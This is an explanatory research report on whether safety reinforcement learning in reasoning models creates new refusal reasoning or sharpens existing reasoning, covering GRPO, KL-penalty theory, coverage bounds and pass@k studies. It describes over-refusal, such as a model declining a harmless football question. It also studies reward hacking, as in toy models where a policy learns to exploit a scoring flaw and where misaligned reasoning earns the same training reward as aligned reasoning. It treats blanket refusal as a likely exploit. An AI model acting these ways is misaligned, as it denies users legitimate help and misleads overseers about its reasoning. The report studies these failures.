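# Does safety reinforcement learning discover new refusal reasoning or sharpen what supervised training seeded?

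## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Developers often make such models safer in two steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect examples of sensible reasoning about harmful requests and train the model to reproduce them token by token. The second is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the better-rated kind more likely. This second step is safety RL when the score measures how safe a response is, and usually also how helpful.

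Reinforcement learning (RL) can leave a model noticeably safer than it was after supervised training, but how it does so is less clear. RL may give the model new ways of reasoning about harmful requests, or it may only make the model use its existing ones more often. Most research on this question concerns mathematics, where researchers disagree. According to *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026), which extends the dispute to software agents, some researchers find that RL-trained models do worse than their starting models when both get many attempts at a problem. Others report that prolonged training expands the range of problems a model can solve, and some attribute the outcome to the training data and the mix of tasks.

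### From pretraining to refusal

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text rather than conversing. Given a question about the capital of France, it may continue with more questions about capitals. This example comes from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on what happens after pretraining. Instruction tuning, a round of SFT on questions paired with answers, teaches the model to reply.

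Reasoning models usually get a further supervised stage before RL, the warm-start, so that they begin RL with useful behaviour and the right format. DeepSeek, which calls this stage a "cold start", used more than 100,000 reasoning samples for it when training R1. The warm-start helps because RL can only reward responses that the model produces. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) cites work on reading tables from images where early accuracy was so low that the reward gave almost no guidance until researchers added supervised training. Several 2026 models train a set of specialists and merge them into one model, but supervised training followed by RL is still the core of each specialist's training.

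SFT trains the model to match a fixed text one token at a time. Lambert explains that RL instead scores whole responses and can push the model away from bad ones as well as towards good ones.

Two prompts from Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, show what this looks like for refusal. They gave a small model a warm-start and then safety RL. One of their warm-start examples answers the question "How can I learn to steal people's wallets?" The reasoning trace sits between a pair of markers and opens by restating the question. The visible answer, an apology and a refusal, comes after the closing marker. The refusal reasoning is the text between the markers, where the model works out whether and how to decline.

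The other prompt is "How do I shoot a goal in football?", which is harmless but contains a violent-looking verb. Kim and colleagues show how two versions of their model responded. For one version, RL used only harmful prompts. Its trace includes the possibility of deliberately injuring another player and notes that the user may just want to get better at the sport, but ends in favor of caution. The model then declined and suggested learning the rules instead. This is over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it looks harmful. For the other version, RL used equal parts harmful and harmless prompts, and the model went through technique and timing and gave the instructions.

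The over-refusing trace contains a guess at the user's intent, an appeal to guidelines, and a search for a safe alternative to offer before it ends in refusal. Each is a strategy, meaning a kind of reasoning that can be worded in many ways. The same strategy can lead to a refusal or to help, so a change in how often a model refuses does not by itself show that its reasoning has changed.

### How group-based reinforcement learning works

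Kim and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this algorithm, and much of the work on reasoning models now uses some variant of it. For each prompt, GRPO runs as follows.

1. The model samples a group of complete responses, called rollouts. Kim and colleagues took eight per prompt.
2. A reward function gives each rollout a score. In mathematics this can be a check against the known answer; in safety it is often the output of another model that rates harmfulness.
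3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each rollout's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage.
4. Training raises the probability of every token in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one.

Suppose six of eight answers to the wallet question score 1 and two score 0. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each safe answer gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each unsafe one about −1.73. If only one of the eight answers were safe, its advantage would be about +2.65. Training therefore reinforces a rare safe answer strongly, provided the model generates one.

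If all eight rollouts score the same, every advantage is zero and the prompt adds no reward signal. Many versions of GRPO also penalise drift from a reference model, usually the one that entered RL, and that penalty still applies. Ties are common when a task is far too easy or far too hard, as *RePO* (2025) points out. Some researchers filter them out. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, counts a group only if it contains at least one correct and one incorrect answer. This report calls a group informative if its rewards differ. The problems most in need of a new approach are the ones where every rollout fails, so they supply no reward signal, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains for mathematics.

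In safety training, the problem is more often that prompts are too easy. Kim and colleagues give a safety reward of 1 to any answer that a moderation system scores below 0.1 in every category of harm, regardless of the reasoning trace. A curt refusal, a careful refusal with reasons and a helpful redirection can all score 1. When eight answers to a prompt all score 1, RL has no basis for preferring the thoughtful one.

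GRPO also doesn't identify which part of a rollout earned the score. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) shows how this affects any feature of a response, such as a phrase or a type of step. With pass-or-fail rewards, the update's push towards a feature is proportional to the share of successful rollouts containing it minus the share of failed rollouts containing it. If guessing at the user's intent appears in five of the six safe answers about wallets and in neither of the unsafe ones, it becomes more common. An opening "Okay" that appears in all eight answers gets no push.

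### Three meanings of "new"

When people say that RL taught a model something new, they can mean at least three things.

The weakest sense of discovery is new wording. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) measures it as the proportion of short word sequences in a rollout that have never appeared before, and finds that this proportion falls during training. The measure is easy to compute, but it can count a rephrased idea as new. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) similarly notes that training methods that add token-level randomness rarely produce much variety in high-level reasoning.

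A new strategy is a stronger claim. It requires a way of reasoning that was missing before, whatever words carry it.

RL can also produce new use, where the model applies an old strategy to prompts that did not previously trigger it. Several studies of mathematical reasoning suggest that much of RL's effect is new use. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reviews research finding that base models already backtrack and check their work, and that reasoning models mainly learn when to do so. *Select and Improve* (2026) similarly finds that RL can train a model to use different strategies learned in pretraining for different problems.

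New use is easy to mistake for the other two, as the football question shows. No warm-start example discussed football, so every sentence of the over-refusing trace about players and fair play is new wording. The reasoning also looks new, because finding a hidden threat in an innocent question about sport is odd and no example demonstrated it. But the warm-start prompts were all harmful, and suspecting harm, declining and offering something safer is an ordinary way to handle such prompts. RL on harmful prompts alone seems to have extended that habit to a harmless question. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that the model fell back on the shortest kind of reasoning it had seen in the warm-start. In a more extreme case they describe, some warm-start examples had nothing between the reasoning markers, and after RL the model skipped its reasoning and refused the football question outright. Someone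 who saw only the finished model might think RL had invented this shortcut, but it was already in the supervised data. Kim and colleagues illustrate each behaviour with a single response and give no rates, so the evidence is anecdotal and suggests a mechanism without measuring how often it occurs.

### Sharpening, expansion and discovery

Sharpening means raising the frequency of good responses that the starting policy (the model as it stands when RL begins) could already produce. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes it as the model growing more confident in its existing preferences and concentrating probability on outputs it already treated as plausible. Researchers usually detect sharpening with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses succeeds. Sharpening raises pass@1 but does not raise pass@k at large k.

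Expansion is a rise at large k, so that problems out of the starting policy's practical reach become solvable. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gives a stricter definition, under which RL must solve something that the base model could not solve with unlimited attempts. This definition is hard to apply in practice because a language model normally gives some tiny probability to almost any string of tokens, and nobody can sample forever. Experiments therefore use a large, fixed number of attempts.

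Discovery is the appearance of a strategy that was absent from the demonstrations and that heavy sampling of the starting policy did not find. Discovery and expansion can each occur without the other. A model may solve more problems at large k because it makes fewer errors in long calculations while using the same method. It could also learn a better way of declining a request that it already declined reliably, and counting successes would miss the change. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* therefore treats large-k scores as proxies for diverse reasoning, not as proof of discovery. These scores are likely to be poor proxies in the case of refusal, because a bland "I can't help with that" is so easy to sample.

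Three tests give the idea of discovery some teeth:

- **Sampling.** Many samples from the starting policy, on the same prompts, do not contain the strategy.
- **Demonstrations.** The strategy does not appear in the supervised examples.
- **Removal.** The strategy still appears after RL when researchers take the supervised examples most likely to have taught it out of the data and train again.

The removal test is useful alongside the demonstration test because someone reading through the data has to recognise the strategy, and can easily miss a similar one that looks different. Removing the suspected examples and retraining checks whether the strategy depended on them. The empty reasoning traces already fail the demonstration test, so they don't need the removal test.

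The experiments by Abdulsalam and colleagues are close to a worked example. They trained Qwen3-4B, a mid-sized open model, to simplify Boolean circuits, which are lists of logic gates. They disguised the gates as meaningless tokens so that the model could not use what it already knew, and a supervised stage taught it to eliminate one gate at a time. Then they limited response length so that this method could not finish the harder circuits. To solve those, the model had to combine several eliminations into a single step, a "macro". The supervised stage had shown none of the macros they later studied.

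The starting policy solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted the limit, but rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, the model used 16 attempts and solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits in each of four increasingly difficult bands. Every solution used at least one valid macro. New wording cannot explain the result, because the variable names changed from circuit to circuit. The model also correctly applied a macro that training had never required on seven of nine circuits, while the starting policy used no macro it had not been shown.

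The evidence on removal comes from a companion experiment and is more complicated. The researchers pretrained a small model from scratch on an artificial grammar, using data that contained single rewriting steps and no shortcuts. RL still produced the shortcuts, but only if the pretraining data had included enough runs of consecutive simplifying steps. When the researchers kept the overall number of simplifying steps high but broke up the runs, the shortcuts never reliably emerged. Anyone running a removal test for refusal therefore has to specify whether they removed examples of the reasoning itself or the components it is built from.

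It is doubtful how far this result carries over to refusal. A program can determine whether each step of a circuit is a macro, but a person or another model has to judge whether two refusal traces follow the same strategy. The length limit on circuits also ruled out the old method, so the model needed a new one. Nothing comparable rules out a plain refusal, which is short, always available and enough for a full safety score. Pressure to find anything better would have to come from the helpfulness reward and ambiguous prompts. The circuit result shows that GRPO can build a new strategy from a supervised starting point, but safety rewards may seldom push it to do so.

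### Why the answer matters

If safety RL only sharpens existing reasoning, pretraining and the supervised data limit how safely the model can behave. If neither contains a way of handling a deceptive request, RL will not produce one, however good the reward, and a bad habit in the demonstrations may spread. Developers should then focus on the range and quality of the demonstrations. If RL discovers new reasoning, the demonstrations only need to get the model started, and reward design and the choice of prompts deserve more attention.

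The answer may also depend on scale. Lambert describes an "elicitation" view, on which everything after pretraining draws out and amplifies what the base model already contains, and he expects it to hold only for lighter training recipes. Kim and colleagues ran RL on four graphics processors (GPUs) for five to ten hours, or 20 to 40 GPU-hours. By Lambert's account, the RL stage of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model about twenty times larger, took 200 GPUs four weeks, or about 134,000 GPU-hours. If he is right, sharpening should be easiest to find in small published safety runs, and finding it there would be weak evidence about the much longer runs at the leading laboratories.

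## Theory: what reinforcement learning can find from a given starting policy

A longer reinforcement learning run gives a model more chances to find new ways of reasoning, but what it can find depends on its starting policy. Theory can roughly quantify this dependence. Most of the results describe simplified models, and those that involve real language models mostly use mathematics problems, so they need some adapting before they apply to refusal.

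### Why rare strategies grow slowly

Suppose a model has a small set of strategies for answering one prompt. Training adjusts a score θ(a) for each strategy a, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, so p(a) is e^θ(a) divided by the sum of e^θ(b) over all strategies b. If strategy a receives reward r(a), the average reward J is the sum of p(a) × r(a) over all strategies.

RL moves each score in the direction that raises J. A small increase in θ(a) raises p(a) at a rate of p(a) × (1 − p(a)), and lowers the probability of every other strategy b at a rate of p(a) × p(b). Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives the policy gradient:

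slope of J in θ(a) = p(a) × (r(a) − J)

The bracketed term is the strategy's advantage, so each strategy's update is its probability times its advantage. Geodesic, an AI safety research group that published several toy models of RL in July 2026, starts from the same formula. In an actual run, the share of rollouts that use the strategy replaces p(a).

Suppose a careful strategy gets a reward of 1 when the average is 0.5, but the model uses it in only 0.1% of responses. Its update is its frequency times its advantage over the average, or 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005. A mediocre strategy that gets a reward of 0.6 and makes up half of all responses has an update of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which is a hundred times as large even though its advantage is only a fifth as large. Early training may therefore mostly reinforce the mediocre strategy.

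When one strategy earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, the time it takes to become common is roughly proportional to one over its starting probability, so a strategy that starts ten times rarer takes about ten times as long. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a similar result for a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns. In that model, the number of scored responses needed for training grows with one over the probability that the base model gives to the correct response.

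GRPO gives a lone success in a group a large advantage, but the policy has to sample that success first. With eight rollouts per group, a strategy with a probability of one in a million per rollout appears in only about eight of every million groups.

### How far a drift penalty lets a strategy grow

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is the average, over the trained model's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. The training objective is to maximise reward minus this penalty.

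*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best policy under this objective. At the optimum, no small shift of probability between responses can help, so every response y satisfies

r(y) − β × (log(p(y) / p₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

where p₀ is the starting policy and λ is a constant that keeps the probabilities adding up to one. Solving for p(y) gives

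p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

The optimal policy is the starting policy with each response's probability multiplied by e^(reward/β) and then renormalized, where β is the weight on the KL penalty. With β at 0.1 and a reward gap of 1, the odds of a good response over a bad one are multiplied by e^10, or about 22,000. If those odds start at one in a million, they end at about 2 in 100. With β at 0.05, the factor is e^20, or about 485 million, and the same odds end at about 485 to 1.

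If two responses earn the same reward, their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Invisible Leash?* that with pass-or-fail rewards, the total probability of correct responses rises while their relative proportions stay the same. If curt refusals outnumber reasoned ones ten to one at the start and both earn full reward, the ratio is still ten to one at the optimum.

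### What a run of ordinary size samples

The optimum describes where training would settle if it could weigh every possible response. An actual run can only learn from what it samples. Consider a small safety run with 2,000 prompts, 3 passes through them and 8 rollouts per prompt, which makes 48,000 rollouts in all. If a strategy's probability were the same on every prompt and did not change during training, it would appear about this often:

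| Starting probability | Expected appearances | Chance of never appearing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 48 | almost none |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.8 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.48 | 62% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.048 | 95% |

The one-in-a-million strategy could rise to 2 in 100 at the KL optimum, but this run would probably never sample it. At these settings, the number of samples limits the run more than the KL penalty does.

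To become more common, a strategy must also appear on prompts where the usual response fails. The strategy with 48 appearances will nearly always occur only once in its group, and if the plain refusals beside it also score 1, the group is not informative.

The same arithmetic applies to tests for discovery. Wu and colleagues calculate that when 8,192 samples contain no success, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.00037, at 95% confidence. A strategy that rare would appear around 18 times in the run just described. So a strategy can be missing from thousands of samples of the starting policy and still be common enough for RL to find and reinforce. Researchers would need about 144,000 samples without the strategy to be 95% confident that, at its starting rate, it would be expected to appear less than once in the run.

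Three passes help here only because RL draws new rollouts on each pass. Some methods use less compute by drawing responses once and training on that stored set. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves that extra training cannot make up for a response missing from the set, even with perfect optimisation.

### Why the leading strategy pulls further ahead

The KL-regularized optimum keeps equally rewarded strategies in their starting proportions, but ordinary gradient training may not. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) study a weighted mixture of fixed policies, each a complete way of responding, in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. RL can change only the weights, which follow the softmax gradient with no KL penalty. They prove that the weight of every policy earning less than the maximum reward approaches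 zero. Among policies tied for the maximum, the one with the largest starting weight keeps increasing its lead.

Tied policies have the same advantage, so the policy gradient gives the more common one the larger update. The difference between their scores keeps growing as long as a worse policy remains in the mixture.

The effect can be large. Suppose a model starts with 60% curt refusals, 20% reasoned refusals and 20% unsafe answers, and every refusal gets a reward of 1 and every unsafe answer gets 0. Following the gradient until unsafe answers fall to 1% raises curt refusals to about 90% but lowers reasoned refusals to about 9%, even though every reasoned refusal got the full reward. A KL-penalised optimum with the same 1% of unsafe answers would have about 74% curt refusals and 25% reasoned refusals.

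Where a real run lands between these two outcomes is uncertain. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself creates the pressure to collapse onto one outcome, and that a KL penalty only counteracts this pressure. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a real network may be unable to represent the ideal policy, which removes bad outputs and keeps the good ones in the same proportions. The network can easily learn to repeat one good output, though, so a very small β tends to push it toward doing that.

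Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that, under conditions on the learning rate and response length, GRPO and two related algorithms concentrate on a single strategy with high probability. In their mathematics experiments, accuracy eventually collapsed under five training recipes, including GRPO with a KL penalty. They also prove that a fixed KL penalty cannot prevent concentration when the gap in reward between the best and second-best strategies is large enough relative to the penalty coefficient β.

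There is no such lead in an exact tie, but exact ties may be uncommon in safety training, where the reward often comes from another model's score. If that model rates curt refusals just 0.05 higher than reasoned ones, a β of 0.01 multiplies the odds of a curt refusal over a reasoned one by e^5, or about 148. A slight quirk in the grader could therefore determine which style of refusal remains after training.

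Chance can also determine which of two equally rewarded actions a policy comes to favour. In one of Geodesic's toy models, two such actions start with equal probability, and the simulated runs drift towards one or the other depending on the first few samples. The runs vary less with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Two safety runs from the same warm start might likewise settle on different styles of refusal.

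Another of Geodesic's models suggests that the benefit of a good start can be temporary when rewards are unequal. In it, a policy can solve a task faithfully, which works 80% of the time, or exploit a flaw in the scoring, which always works. If both behaviours are equally likely at the start, the policy learns the exploit. If the exploit is rare enough at the start, the policy learns the faithful solution first but switches to the exploit with enough further training. When updates come from small samples, the policy sometimes learns the exploit early even from a favourable start.

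Blanket refusal could be the exploit in safety training. If the reward measures only safety, refusing every request always earns it, while judging each request on its merits sometimes produces an unsafe answer. A warm start with few blanket refusals would then delay over-refusal, but a long enough run would still produce it unless the reward changed.

These models have three actions, a single task and a particular way of setting probabilities, so Geodesic warns that they do not prove language models behave this way. Barzdukas and colleagues' proof also assumes that the component policies stay fixed, although in their experiment with two trained personas, Alice and Bob, RL selected between them much as the theory predicts.

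### When the reward covers only the answer

A safety reward usually scores only the visible answer y, not the reasoning trace z. In that case, the KL optimum gives each pair a probability proportional to p₀(z, y) × e^(r(y)/β). The reward factor depends only on y, so it cancels when we condition on the answer. Among responses that end in a given answer, the optimum therefore has the same distribution of reasoning traces as the starting policy.

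Reasoning can still change overall, because some kinds of reasoning lead to good answers more often. Geodesic shows that each pattern of reasoning has an effective reward, the average reward of the answers it leads to. When patterns have equal effective rewards, the one that is most common at the start tends to win, as with the tied strategies described earlier.

Geodesic illustrates this with a model that has three patterns of thought: ineffective, aligned and misaligned. The aligned and misaligned patterns succeed equally often in training, but only the aligned one keeps doing so on unfamiliar tasks. Three simulated runs start with different mixtures of the two. Their success rates in training are identical throughout, so a developer watching the reward could not tell them apart, yet only the run that started with more aligned than misaligned thinking does well on the unfamiliar tasks.

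The same point applies to refusal, as in the wallet and football questions. A model might decline to help steal wallets because it has worked out that the user wants to rob someone, or because it reacts to the word "steal". If all the training prompts are harmful, both habits earn full reward. They lead to different answers on the football question, where reacting to "steal" causes over-refusal. Adding harmless prompts and rewarding helpful answers to them gives the two habits different effective rewards, which fits Kim and colleagues' result with mixed prompts.

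An answer-only reward can favour better reasoning if the training prompts include cases where worse reasoning leads to the wrong answer. Otherwise, the reasoning the model ends up with depends on the starting policy and chance.

### Coverage bounds

The sampling arithmetic assumed a fairly naive search, and a cleverer algorithm might need fewer tries. Exploration theory asks how much cleverness can help.

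*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) measures coverage with a coefficient. The coefficient is the largest ratio, over all prompts and responses, of a response's probability under the KL-penalised optimum to its probability under the starting policy, so a high coefficient means poor coverage. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the coefficient cannot exceed e^10, the factor of 22,000 from the KL formula.

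They count separately how many responses an algorithm must have scored and how many it must generate. Their main lower bound is on the number generated. In the worst case, any algorithm must either score a sizeable fraction of all possible responses or generate a number of responses that grows with the coverage coefficient, up to a ceiling set by β.

The proof uses a problem in which one good response is hidden among many others. An algorithm has only two ways to find it. It can search through possible settings of the model until one makes that response likely, which takes time exponential in the number of adjustable features. Or it can sample from the starting policy until the response turns up, which takes about as many tries as the coverage coefficient.

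Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, find a related limit for models trained on their own scores with no outside feedback. They use "sharpening" for training that moves a model towards the responses it already scores highest. In the case they analyse, the highest-scoring response is the one the model is most likely to produce, and the number of samples required grows with the average of one over that response's probability. Safety RL usually has an outside grader, which can add information the model lacks, but it can reward a good response only after the model produces one.

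Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show how the limit depends on the number of steps in a problem. If the base model does no better than guessing on a problem with N steps and k options at each step, rewarding only the final answer may require on the order of k^N scored responses. Rewarding every step can reduce this to about N × k. For 20 steps with 10 options each, that means about 200 scored responses instead of 10^20, ignoring factors common to both results. Rewarding each step of refusal reasoning could help in the same way, but it would need a grader that can judge whether each step is sound.

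Their model assumes that each prompt has exactly one correct response, but a harmful request has a huge number of acceptable refusals. Coverage of safe answers is therefore likely to be much better than these worst cases suggest. Discovery, however, depends on coverage of a particular way of reasoning, which can be poor even when coverage of safe answers is good.

Supervised training can improve coverage. According to *The Coverage Principle* (2025), coverage is necessary and sufficient for later training to succeed, and next-token prediction tends to improve it. But the usual training loss can be a poor guide to coverage, so the warm-start checkpoint with the lowest loss may not be the best starting point for RL.

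### Can reinforcement learning leave its starting support?

A stronger claim is that RL cannot produce responses outside the starting policy's support, the set of responses to which that policy gives some probability. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2025) argues that RL from human feedback therefore cannot extend a base model's reasoning. The KL formula seems to imply this limit, because a starting probability of zero stays zero when multiplied by any reward factor.

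Lv and colleagues define a model as capable of answering a question if it gives the correct answer any probability above zero. Wu and colleagues point out that a softmax over tokens never produces a probability of zero, unless the sampling settings rule out unlikely tokens. By Lv and colleagues' definition, almost any language model is already capable of writing almost anything, so the claim that RL can only find answers the starting model is capable of puts no practical limit on RL.

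A more useful version of the claim replaces zero probability with a small threshold. *SAGE* (2026) states, roughly, the theorem that standard RL with a KL penalty cannot give a correct response noticeable probability unless the reference model already did. This cannot hold for every threshold and every penalty weight β. If the threshold is 1 in 1,000 and β is 0.1, a response that starts at one in a million is well above the threshold at the KL optimum. Wu and colleagues derive a similar result for pass-or-fail rewards, where a response can cross the threshold, but when they measured existing models, they found more problems lost than gained.

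Sampling remains the main obstacle, but language models have some ways around it that the simple menu of strategies leaves out. One is that responses share parameters, so an update on one response can change the log-probability of another. Huang, Xu and Li describe this effect with a coupling term, the dot product of the two responses' gradients. If the term is positive, rewarding a response the model sampled also raises the log-probability of one it did not sample. In their tests on mathematics problems, coupling was much more positive between correct solutions that used the same method than between those that used different methods.

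Coupling could spread refusal reasoning from one prompt to another. A model might learn to infer intent on prompts where that strategy is common and earns reward, then start using it on prompts where sampling would almost never have found it. Coupling can also spread bad habits, as the over-refusal of the football question may illustrate. It is more likely to extend an existing strategy to new prompts than to produce a new one, because a strategy has to exist somewhere before training can spread it.

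Many small updates can also produce strategies that a single update cannot. Suppose a complex strategy combines four moves, each with an independent probability of 3%, so the full combination has a probability of less than one in a million. If other prompts reward each move separately and training raises each to 70%, the probability of the combination rises to about 24%, even if the model has never sampled all four moves together. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues more generally that sharpening simple skills can look like the sudden creation of a complex one.

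Abdulsalam and colleagues' circuit results fit this account, since their model's new macros combined steps it could already perform. A refusal strategy could similarly combine noticing an ambiguity, weighing the possible intentions and finding a safe alternative. But the argument requires each step to raise the reward by itself. If a curt refusal always gets full reward, none of these steps has an advantage, so training doesn't make them more common.

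Some training recipes also reset the reference model for the KL penalty. ProRL, a long-running RL project that Wu and colleagues examine, does this periodically. If the current model becomes the new reference, the reward factor multiplies the odds again from their current level. With β at 0.1, one full round takes odds of one in a million to about 2 in 100, and a second takes them to about 485 to 1. Each round would have to get close to its optimum to produce these gains, but a fixed β does not set a permanent limit if the reference is reset.

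It also matters why a response is rare. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) finds that, on arithmetic problems with several valid solutions, RL makes the model less likely to begin an alternative solution but leaves it able to continue one. When the researchers inserted a minimal opening into the model's own failed attempts, it completed 17.6% of them correctly. Some refusal strategies may also be rare because the model seldom starts them, even though it could easily finish them. If so, a few demonstrations that open in the right way could improve coverage a great deal, but results on arithmetic alone can't establish this.

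### What exploration bonuses change

Ordinary RL explores only through the randomness of sampling. An exploration bonus adds a reward for unfamiliar responses, which creates an incentive to move away from responses that already score well.

Bonuses can greatly reduce the number of responses that need scoring. Foster and colleagues discuss an existing algorithm, XPO, whose need for reward data does not grow with the coverage coefficient. Huang, Block and colleagues show that XPO does not need good coverage in their self-training setting when the set of possible models has a favourable structure. But nobody knows how to compute XPO's updates efficiently in general, and the lower bound on how many responses must be generated still applies. Foster and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, methods that only alter the training objective cannot keep both reward data and computation low.

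The SpannerSampling algorithm draws many responses from the starting policy and requests a score only when a pair of them differs enough from what it has already collected. This suits settings where scoring is expensive, such as human review of borderline refusals. It saves much less when scoring is inexpensive, as with an automated moderation system.

For refusal, how a method chooses between equally rewarded strategies may matter more than how much reward data it saves. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, p(a). This cancels the p(a) factor in the policy gradient, so the average update towards a rare strategy no longer shrinks with its probability. Two equally rewarded kinds of refusal would then tend to become equally common, whichever was more common at the start. The rare kind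 must still appear in the samples, and the update is large and noisy when it does. The developer also has to define what counts as a distinct outcome, or the model may gain the extra reward by rewording the same refusal.

A more direct approach is to tell the model what to try. Huang, Xu and Li had another language model write short prompts naming different solution methods, then trained on rollouts from each prompt while keeping any one method from dominating. This approach beat competing methods by up to 13.4 percentage points on mathematics, science and coding tests. Developers could do the same with refusal strategies, which would get around poor coverage without requiring full demonstrations. But the strategies would come from whoever wrote the prompts, so seeing them after training would not mean that RL had discovered them.

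## Counting what the starting model can already do: pass@k studies in mathematics

In theory, whether RL can find a line of reasoning depends on how often the starting policy already produces it. Researchers can check this by sampling many answers to the same problems before and after RL, then comparing which problems each model solves at least once. Most of these studies use mathematics, where a program can grade thousands of answers quickly.

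### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k samples and see whether any of them is correct. For a single problem this gives either 0 or 1, so the result depends heavily on luck. Researchers instead draw a larger number of samples, n, and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate how often a random choice of k samples from the n would include at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

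C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of choices that contain only failures. Suppose a model attempts a problem ten times and gets it right twice. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten attempts, and 56 of them contain no correct answer, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. A benchmark's pass@k score is the average pass@k over all its problems.

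Suppose a starting model solves each problem in a benchmark 5% of the time. After RL, it solves 60% of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the rest. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 54%. But as k grows, the RL model's score levels off at 60%, while the starting model's score passes 60% at k = 18 and approaches 100%.

Researchers usually read crossing curves like these as sharpening, because RL has made some successes more frequent without increasing the number of problems the model can solve. If the RL model ends up clearly below the starting model, it can also no longer solve some problems that the starting model could.

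### The crossover

The current dispute began when Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossing in nearly every comparison. They compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B, with versions of the same models trained by RL on mathematics directly after pretraining. The tests ranged from GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, to the AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. They drew 128 samples per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on the small competition sets.

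The RL models did better at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark that includes many physics problems, the 32B starting model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Results were similar for code generation and visual reasoning. The starting models in the code and visual tests had already been through supervised training, so they are closer to a warm-started safety model.

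The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion. The 7B starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. The RL model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one subset of a coding benchmark, the starting model solved 23 problems and the RL model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

In a GRPO run by Yue and colleagues, longer training raised pass@1 on held-out problems from 10.2% to 28.3% over 450 steps but lowered pass@256 from 69.1% to 63.9%. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, so the penalty did not protect coverage. Sampling 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 8 improved coverage slightly.

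The crossing did not always occur. Early in training, all six RL algorithms tested scored slightly above the starting model on MATH500 at k = 256. But the starting model already solved 96.2% of the 500 problems, and the largest gain was six problems.

Using the same sampling temperature, which controls how random the outputs are, for both models could bias the comparison. RL tends to make outputs less varied, which may put the RL model at a disadvantage when k is large. Yue and colleagues raised the RL model's temperature until its outputs were about as varied as the starting model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's.

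The choice of k can change the conclusion. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, a 4B model trained with RL scored 8.6 points higher than its starting model on AIME problems at k = 64, but the two were level at k = 256, so a study that stopped at 64 attempts might have reported that RL expanded what the model could do.

### What RL fixes on easy problems

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, looked directly at problems that RL had fixed. They found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right afterwards, when it always chose its most likely next token. They then sampled the starting model 64 times on each:

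| k | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model's pass@k | 0.235 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The starting model solved all 29 problems. This is clear evidence of sharpening, but the model already got these problems right nearly a quarter of the time, and a group of eight rollouts would have included a correct answer 78% of the time. We can therefore infer little from this result about problems that the starting model almost never solves.

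Much of the improvement in a related experiment came from formatting. Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a reward that required the correct answer inside a particular wrapper. A short RL run raised the share of responses with the wrapper from 9% to 53%. Accuracy rose from 5% to 17.5% when the wrapper was required, but only from 27.5% to 30.8% when answers were counted regardless of format.

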